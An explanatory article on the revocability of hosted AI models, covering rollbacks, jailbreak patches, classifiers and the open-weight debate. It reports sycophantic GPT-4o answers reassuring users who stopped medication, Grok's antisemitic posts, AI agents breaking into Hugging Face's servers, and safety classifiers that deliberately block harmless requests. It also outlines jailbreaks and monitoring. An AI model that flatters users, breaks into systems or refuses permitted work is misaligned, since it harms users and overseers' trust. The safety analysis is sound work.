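# Revocability and patching after release as a benefit of hosted AI models

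## What can a developer still change after releasing a hosted model?

Revocability is a developer's ability to change an AI model, or to restrict or end access to it, after people have started using it. A developer keeps this ability when it runs the model on its own servers, but permanently gives up most of it by publishing the model for anyone to download. Much of the argument over whether companies should publish their most capable models is about how much that loss matters.

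A developer either keeps a model's weights private or publishes them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of these numbers. Training sets their values, which are then stored in files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with a copy can run the model, pass it on, or change its behaviour by training it further, which is called fine-tuning.

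A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer owns or contracts for. Users reach the model through an app or an API, the interface by which other software sends requests and gets answers, and they never have access to the weights. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. The distinction is not always sharp, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from systems that a company keeps for internal use, through hosted and API access, to full release of weights, data and code. Running a downloaded model can also be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Many users of large open-weight models therefore go through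 a company that runs the model for them. That company can block a user, but the original developer cannot prevent the user from taking the same request to another company with the same weights.

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Its developer first let vetted security partners try it, then widened access and offered an API, and finally released the weights. Until that last step, the developer could still have called off the release.

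### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot a question about a virus. Services differ in their details, so the question's route through the system, as described below, is a composite. It draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their own systems and on the list of controls in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

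A request arrives with some proof of who is sending it, such as a login or an API key. The service checks whether the account is in good standing and within its allowance. O'Brien and colleagues describe blocklists, which shut out particular users by internet address or other identification, and allowlists, which admit only users the developer has approved. They also note that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily but may be unable to identify the people who use apps those customers have built.

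Next the service puts the system prompt in front of the user's text, and the model processes the two together. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, in ordinary language, about how the model should behave.

An input classifier then examines the request. Safety classifiers like this one are smaller AI systems that only recognise harmful requests or answers, and they can stop the main model from responding. A blocked user may still get an answer from another model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the service sends the question to Opus 5, a less capable model that could give less help to someone planning harm.

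If the request passes, the main model writes an answer, which depends on its weights and any refusals the developer has trained into them. An output classifier examines the answer before it reaches the user. The service then logs the exchange, and staff and automated tools can later search the logs for misuse that shows up only across many conversations.

Of these six steps (account check, system prompt, input classifier, model, output classifier, logs), only the model step runs on the hosted model's weights. The other five are software that the developer can rewrite or replace without changing those weights.

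### Four powers and where they act

A developer can undo an update to a hosted model by sending users' requests back to the previous version. To update a chatbot, a company trains the existing model further, which produces a new set of weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Engineers show the model examples of ideal answers, then have it write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A rollback doesn't edit either version's weights, so it depends on the developer having kept the old ones. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, in about a day, after the new version had turned out to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger.

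A developer can patch a jailbreak at several points. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a patch is a change that stops a specific unwanted behaviour after release. The quickest patch may be a new line in the system prompt. Retraining a classifier is more durable, and Anthropic did this for a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026. This retraining changes the classifier's weights but not the main model's. The developer can also retrain the main model to refuse, which does change its weights. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the usual training of this sort steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.

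Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on its safeguards. The company sells two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer and was released to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A developer can also loosen safeguards after release if they are too strict. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier because it was blocking too many harmless questions about symptoms and lab results.

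A developer can withdraw a hosted model by no longer passing requests to it. The weights stay in storage, unaltered, so that the developer can restore the model later. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in June 2026 and brought Fable 5 back within three weeks. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish several degrees of shutdown that are often all called withdrawal: taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, and decommissioning it, which can include destroying its data and systems. Only decommissioning could eliminate the weights, and a developer that eliminates them can no longer restore the model.

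A developer can ban a user at the account check, which leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. This is the narrowest of the four powers and needs the most information, because the developer has to know whom to ban. Anthropic lacked that information when it suspended access for everyone in June 2026. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals away from the two models, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

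A developer can restrict a hosted model without shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on how many prompts a user may send, reductions in how much text the model can take in at once, restrictions on the outside tools it may operate, and bans on particular high-stakes uses. They argue that a company with only an on/off switch will hesitate to use it, because a full shutdown can break whatever customers have come to depend on the model for.

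For models whose weights are public, the same authors call these restrictions "largely unenforceable". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could take back its GPT-4o update but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that it works only where the people running the old version choose to adopt it. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models itself.

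### Reversing access, behaviour and harm

"Reversing a release" can mean reversing access, behaviour or harm. A developer can reverse access by banning users or withdrawing the model, so that people who could use it no longer can. A developer can reverse behaviour with a rollback or patch, so that the model, or the service around it, stops answering in a certain way. No control on a server can reverse harm, because that would mean undoing what people have already done with the answers.

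OpenAI acknowledged that the faulty version of GPT-4o had been urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The rollback stopped new answers of that kind but could not undo anything users had already done over the weekend because of earlier ones. This limitation matters more when the stakes are higher. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The bans denied those people further help but did not remove any text they had already saved.

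A developer can close the accounts of a competitor that is using a hosted model for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. But if the competitor has already collected a few million answers, it still has that training data.

Revocability limits how long a harm can go on, and its value depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the problem and how much damage a user can do before then. A chatbot that flatters people does its damage gradually, so a rollback after three days prevents most of it. A rollback is much less useful once a model has given someone a working recipe for a weapon, because a single disclosure is enough to enable the harm.

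Hosting has other benefits, and the claim that revocability is the main one has to be measured against them.

- Users cannot strip out the safeguards, whereas Casper and colleagues describe external filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights.
- The developer can monitor use across all its customers and look for patterns of abuse.
- It can screen people at entry and reserve its riskiest models for those it has vetted.

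These measures overlap with revocability. A developer often learns through monitoring that there is something to revoke, and a patch does little good if the user can delete it. None of these measures is perfect on a hosted model. Tse and colleagues point out that some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which can override its safety training even though the customers never get the weights.

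### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The US government was weighing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and much of the American industry objected. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. By 2 August he counted 235 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

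*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Its signatories argue that the benefits are worth it, citing cheaper access, more competition, and customers who do not depend on one supplier. On safety, they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more flaws than one company's staff. They also deny that hosting is safe in itself, because closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

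Two of those three failures directly limit revocability. If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the developer has no more control over the stolen copy than over a published one. A developer can also fix only the faults that somebody has noticed, so a fault that outsiders cannot see and insiders have missed will remain. Misuse is a weaker objection, because people misuse open-weight models too, and the developers of those models cannot cut them off.

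An incident that summer supported the defenders' argument. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards mistook the investigation for an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face could not remove the safeguards, so it used open-weight models instead.

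In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and because the weights "cannot be withdrawn" once released. But he opposed a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He instead asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

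Amodei disagreed with the letter about who gains from wide access. He thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years. That is a prediction, and he said that testing should settle such questions. His proposal still follows from the premise about withdrawal, because if nobody can recall a model after release, it has to be checked beforehand. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the open-weight side, and recommend that developers treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability when they intend to publish its weights.

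Both camps had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models of nearly the same quality threaten that business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) put the company's valuation at $965 billion in May and reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of presenting its commercial interest as a safety concern. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever his aim. His opposition to the ban supports that denial, although the testing he wants would also burden his open-weight rivals.

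On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that models run on. Huang has said that wider use of capable models, open or closed, raises demand for those chips, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post* reports. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers on which customers run open models, and many of the smaller signatories build products that get cheaper when the model is free. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. It earns its money mainly from closed models and signed the letter only after it had come out. It had also accused Chinese developers of improper distillation, while the letter defends distillation as a legitimate technique. Fortune (2026) questioned whether such support was genuine. On 23 July, when Fortune's reporters and others pressed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban, he made clear that he opposed it without quite saying so, and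 repeated that "having more models is a good thing".

These interests are a reason to examine each side's forecasts about attackers and defenders closely. They matter less for the claim about control, which Anthropic asserts and its opponents concede even though it weakens their case. The US government did not adopt Amodei's main proposal. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, White House officials told the leading American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would stay outside the government's new voluntary testing programme.

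## What did the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 show about undoing an update?

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long account of its mistakes on 2 May, and The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about how ChatGPT had come to harm some of its users. The rollback went smoothly, but OpenAI had released the update despite doubts among its own testers, and the version it restored had some of the same fault.

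### Why OpenAI released the update

The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's training favours answers that score highly, so a model's behaviour depends heavily on how its answers are scored. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. One of them added a signal to the score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

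Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main part of the score used to train the model, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory sometimes made the flattery worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI had three sources of evidence before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the new version, and *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that they were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. Some of the experts who try each new model by hand, however,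 said that this one felt slightly off.

The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the fault by name before the release. On either account, OpenAI put good metrics ahead of its team's unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

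The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured how much people liked the answers, and the model had gone wrong by learning to give answers that people like. OpenAI's procedures did not make up for this, because the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged the behaviour. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good engineering report on a service outage, and thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had tried the model.

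### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by Saturday he had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery, and promised a fix.

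Users soon posted examples. Willison (2025) quotes one in which ChatGPT called a joke business selling excrement on a stick "genius". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes more worrying examples, in which ChatGPT reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday it started returning users to the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and Altman said that paying users would follow later that day.

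The prompt edit was fast but weak. OpenAI has not confirmed what the edit changed, though Willison suspected that it deleted an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, explained at the time that such an edit could not solve the problem because training had put the sycophancy into the model's weights, where no instruction could simply switch it off. OpenAI later agreed that system prompts are easy to modify but affect answers less than training does. The edit still reduced the harm during the day or so that the full rollback needed.

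### What the rollback left in place

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of bad answers could reach many people. OpenAI had little ability to find out who had been hurt by those answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

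The version OpenAI restored was also a problem. Staff called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. On 28 April Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It said in public posts that users now had an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. That may well have been true compared with HH, but OpenAI still had no test for sycophancy in its release process to check this. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, questioned both whether the fault had gone and whether testing would have prevented it.

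Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April. These suits allege but do not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. They are poor evidence about the update that OpenAI withdrew. Raine had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before that update came out, and their article describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer. If the allegations are correct, they mostly concern versions that OpenAI kept running.

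Later measurements suggest that GPT-4o remained sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, compares the newest GPT-4o with the main GPT-5 model on a set of messages likely to draw a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. A reduction that large was possible only because much sycophancy remained three months after the rollback. The size of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, and a model can learn to score well on a particular measure without improving as much elsewhere.

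*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison, also supports this. An AI model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and held 14 conversations of 20 turns each with both GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Two research assistants graded every answer for sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behaviour per turn as GPT-5, which was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The sample is small and the graders agreed only moderately with each other, but a difference of that size is unlikely to come from grading alone.

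There is less sign of progress across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. The paper used a different measure from OpenAI's, and one company can improve a bad model without moving the average much. But the result fits what experts told Fortune (2025) just after the rollback, that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train their models.

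None of these studies measured HH itself, and outsiders no longer can. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI has provided dates from November 2024, and the company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### A faster reversal: Grok in July 2025

Two intervals are useful for comparing reversals. The time to detect runs from the release of a fault until the developer recognises it, and the time to fix runs from then until the faulty behaviour stops.

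Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, made a series of antisemitic remarks and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts. xAI traced the fault to an update in the software around the language model. In a statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, the company said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the model itself was not the cause. The update was active for 16 hours. The Post Millennial quotes xAI as saying that it began at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, so the company removed the faulty code at around 3 pm the next day.

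xAI used other controls as well. It deleted offending posts and announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) carried that announcement at about 6 pm Pacific time. The company also froze Grok's account on X that evening but let people go on using the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Because Grok's replies were public posts on a network under the same ownership, xAI could remove the text itself.

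The 16-hour update may not explain all of Grok's antisemitic output. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) notes that Grok had already repeated a trope about Jewish control of Hollywood studios on 5 July, two days before the faulty code went in. As with GPT-4o, restoring the earlier state removed the worst behaviour but did not establish that the earlier state was sound.

| | ChatGPT, April version (HH) | ChatGPT, March version (GG) | Grok |
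|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | Late March 2025 | 7 July 2025 |
| Company recognises the fault | By 27 April | By 28 April | Within 16 hours |
| First mitigation | Prompt edit, late on 27 April | Changes to the system prompt | Removal of the faulty code after 16 hours |
| Faulty version no longer the default | 29 April, about four days after full release | August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | 8 July |

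Grok's fault was easy to notice and remove. Anyone on X could read the posts, hardly anyone would defend them, and engineers could remove the code that caused them without changing the model. The fault in the April ChatGPT update took longer to notice and remove because the conversations were private and the fault was in the model's weights. But OpenAI had an earlier version ready, and many users were demanding it.

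The March version had neither advantage. That month, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August. OpenAI was technically able to withdraw a version throughout those months, so the delay came from what the company noticed, what it was willing to give up, and how long it took to train something better.

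### What a developer needs before something goes wrong

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out what a timely reversal requires, drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. They use the term "deployment corrections" for a developer's options, which range from restricting particular users to full shutdown. A developer can combine these, for example by closing a model to the public while hospitals or emergency services keep access, and can also fall back to an older model. O'Brien and colleagues also caution, in a point that closely fits the GPT-4o case, that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

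O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, starting with preparation. A developer should work out what could go wrong, decide what evidence will trigger a response, write down who may order one, and arrange substitutes for customers who depend on the model. OpenAI had prepared the tools well, since it had kept the old version and staff could change the system prompt late on a Sunday night. But it had no measure of sycophancy that could serve as a trigger. It also had no equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line and which O'Brien and colleagues mention as a way of sharing authority. OpenAI's testers could object to the April update but could not hold it back.

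The second stage is monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues recommend repeated testing after release, automated checks of the model's inputs and outputs, and attention to user reports and the press. Someone then has to separate real incidents from false alarms, which is hard because staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. In one of their invented scenarios, the service shuts off automatically for nearly all customers when they mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. That trigger would probably have missed the ChatGPT fault, since the typical user in the A/B test was satisfied. OpenAI learned about HH within days largely because its most vocal users hated it. Monitoring mostly failed for GG, whose effects were more gradual.

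Execution, the third stage, consists of containment, which stops a problem from spreading, and remediation, which removes its cause. The prompt edit and the rollback successfully contained the problem. Remediation came only in August, with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to be less sycophantic.

The paper also warns that some failures move too fast for people to contain. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. The paper therefore suggests that developers automate their response where a single answer, such as instructions for making a new pathogen, could do the damage.

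The last stage is recovery, in which the developer decides whether the service is safe to restore, informs customers and investigates the cause. OpenAI investigated well: within a week it had identified the likely causes, published them and admitted that it had overruled its testers. Its decision about what to restore was weaker. O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, before a developer puts a repaired model back. OpenAI restored the earlier version, GG, within a day, while its sycophancy tests were still in development.

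### What OpenAI has changed since

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

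By August, OpenAI had a sycophancy score and was using it in testing and training. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. A longer version of the addendum lists a new test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

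Monitoring has improved too. OpenAI now searches conversations for mentions of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents if a child seems to be planning to hurt themselves. From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, the company estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had no comparable figure in April. Outside experts agree that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o, but a team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

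Outsiders can find the tests and their results in published documents. The promise to block launches is harder to verify, because an update that OpenAI abandons for being sycophantic may never become public. Changes in behaviour are also still difficult to track. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

### Why a company might not pull back

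A developer that has the tools to withdraw a model may still decide not to. O'Brien and colleagues list several reasons. A withdrawal that breaks customers' products damages the developer's reputation, and those customers may move to a competitor, or sue if their contracts do not allow for a withdrawal. A cautious company suffers this harm while a less cautious rival takes its business. The cautious company may also doubt that withdrawal will achieve much if open-weight models are about to reach the same level of ability.

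The same competition can distort the original decision to release. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies in a hurry will play down risks before release and rely too heavily on correcting them afterwards. OpenAI said it launched the April update because users approved of it, and did not mention how easily it could reverse the decision, so this case neither confirms nor refutes the worry.

Their remedies are mostly commercial. Developers can write the right to withdraw a model into their contracts, offer customers an older version in the meantime, and compensate them for lost service. Companies could also share the losses through a common fund, as shipowners do. These measures matter more as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either.

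The April rollback was an easy case by this standard. The previous version, GG, was nearly as capable, and the loudest users wanted it back. OpenAI declined to go back further, which would have meant losing real improvements. When it replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August, some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon made the old model available again. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. His announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

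## How are jailbreaks patched on a hosted model, and do the patches hold?

Rolling back a model does little to stop a jailbreak, because older versions often have the same weakness. The developer has to build a new defence instead, often by retraining the safety classifiers around the model. These patches can stop nearly all repetitions of the original attack, but they work less well on new variants and tend to block some harmless requests too.

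### From a report to a live patch

The developer first has to learn that a jailbreak exists. Some reports come from outsiders, including researchers whom AI companies pay through bug bounties for finding ways past the safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws, and announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

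An attacker who means harm will not file a report, so the developer also has to search its logs. Classifiers that work during a conversation have to be fast and cheap to run, but afterwards there is more time, and Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper addition, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after answering and states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, and how urgently a person should look. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

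Those percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so a harmful conversation that neither the method nor that system flagged would not count as a miss. But Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

Staff then check whether the jailbreak is real and how much it matters, and people can disagree about both. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have bypassed its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available in public sources. The company added that he had only bypassed the model's own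 refusals, and that the classifiers guarding against the worst misuse work separately from the model. That distinction is technically sound, but it also means that the company decides what counts as a jailbreak of its own product.

If staff decide to act, they need training examples, and a report may contain only a few. A language model can write many more that apply the same approach to different harmful requests. The classifier also needs harmless examples, or it may learn to block anything on the same subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes generating both kinds from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language listing what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for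 each category, and software then creates variations by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak methods.

Next, engineers retrain the classifier on these examples and measure its false positives, the harmless requests it blocks. The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Engineers can test a threshold by running the new classifier on real traffic and recording what it would have blocked.

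When the results are acceptable, the developer replaces the old classifier on its servers. Every user's requests then go through the new one, and nobody has to install anything.

The developer could instead retrain the main model to refuse, but this is slower. The main model is much larger and does many different things, so training that stops one kind of answer can change others. In OpenAI's April 2025 update, changes that had looked good separately combined badly. A classifier has a single task, so engineers mainly need to know how many harmful exchanges it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Its smaller size also helps. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), versions of Haiku, Anthropic's small model, guarded the much larger Opus 4.

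Even so, a careful classifier update can take weeks. Anthropic announced its repair of Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 days after the government intervened, and it spent "several weeks" on the revised biology rules it released that August.

### The Fable 5 patch of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it issued the 12 June order that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report, and restored access on 1 July.

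According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. As with biology questions, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, in this case Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic's announcement gives no success rate for modified versions of that technique, which a determined attacker would try next. It also omits the number of attempts used to calculate the 99%.

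The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the versions of the safeguards from before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful support from a body with relevant expertise, but the published verdict is Anthropic's summary and gives no test results. The verdict also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed, so a safeguard can be very strong by current standards and still have a gap that a capable team finds within days of release.

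CAISI had done this kind of work before. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI and its British counterpart access to the company's systems at various stages of development. This access lets government testers look for weaknesses before release, when fixing them disrupts nobody.

Anthropic acknowledged that the patch, a new classifier, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive before the suspension. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judges the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gives the question "What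 is protein?" as an example.

### Why the classifier blocks harmless requests on purpose

Some of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that it believes are probably harmless but that don't look clearly safe, and it calls this band a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

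- **Prohibited uses** help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual uses** are normal work for security professionals but closely resemble an attack, such as testing a network by breaking into it.
- **Low-risk dual uses** tend towards defence, such as finding vulnerabilities that other available tools can already find.
- **Benign uses** include debugging, fixing known flaws and analysing logs.

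Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. Because of their safety margin, they also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

The margin gives the developer some room for error, because a jailbreak may get past the classifier but reach only material in the margin. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this group, since it unlocked what the company considers routine defensive work. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for that model.

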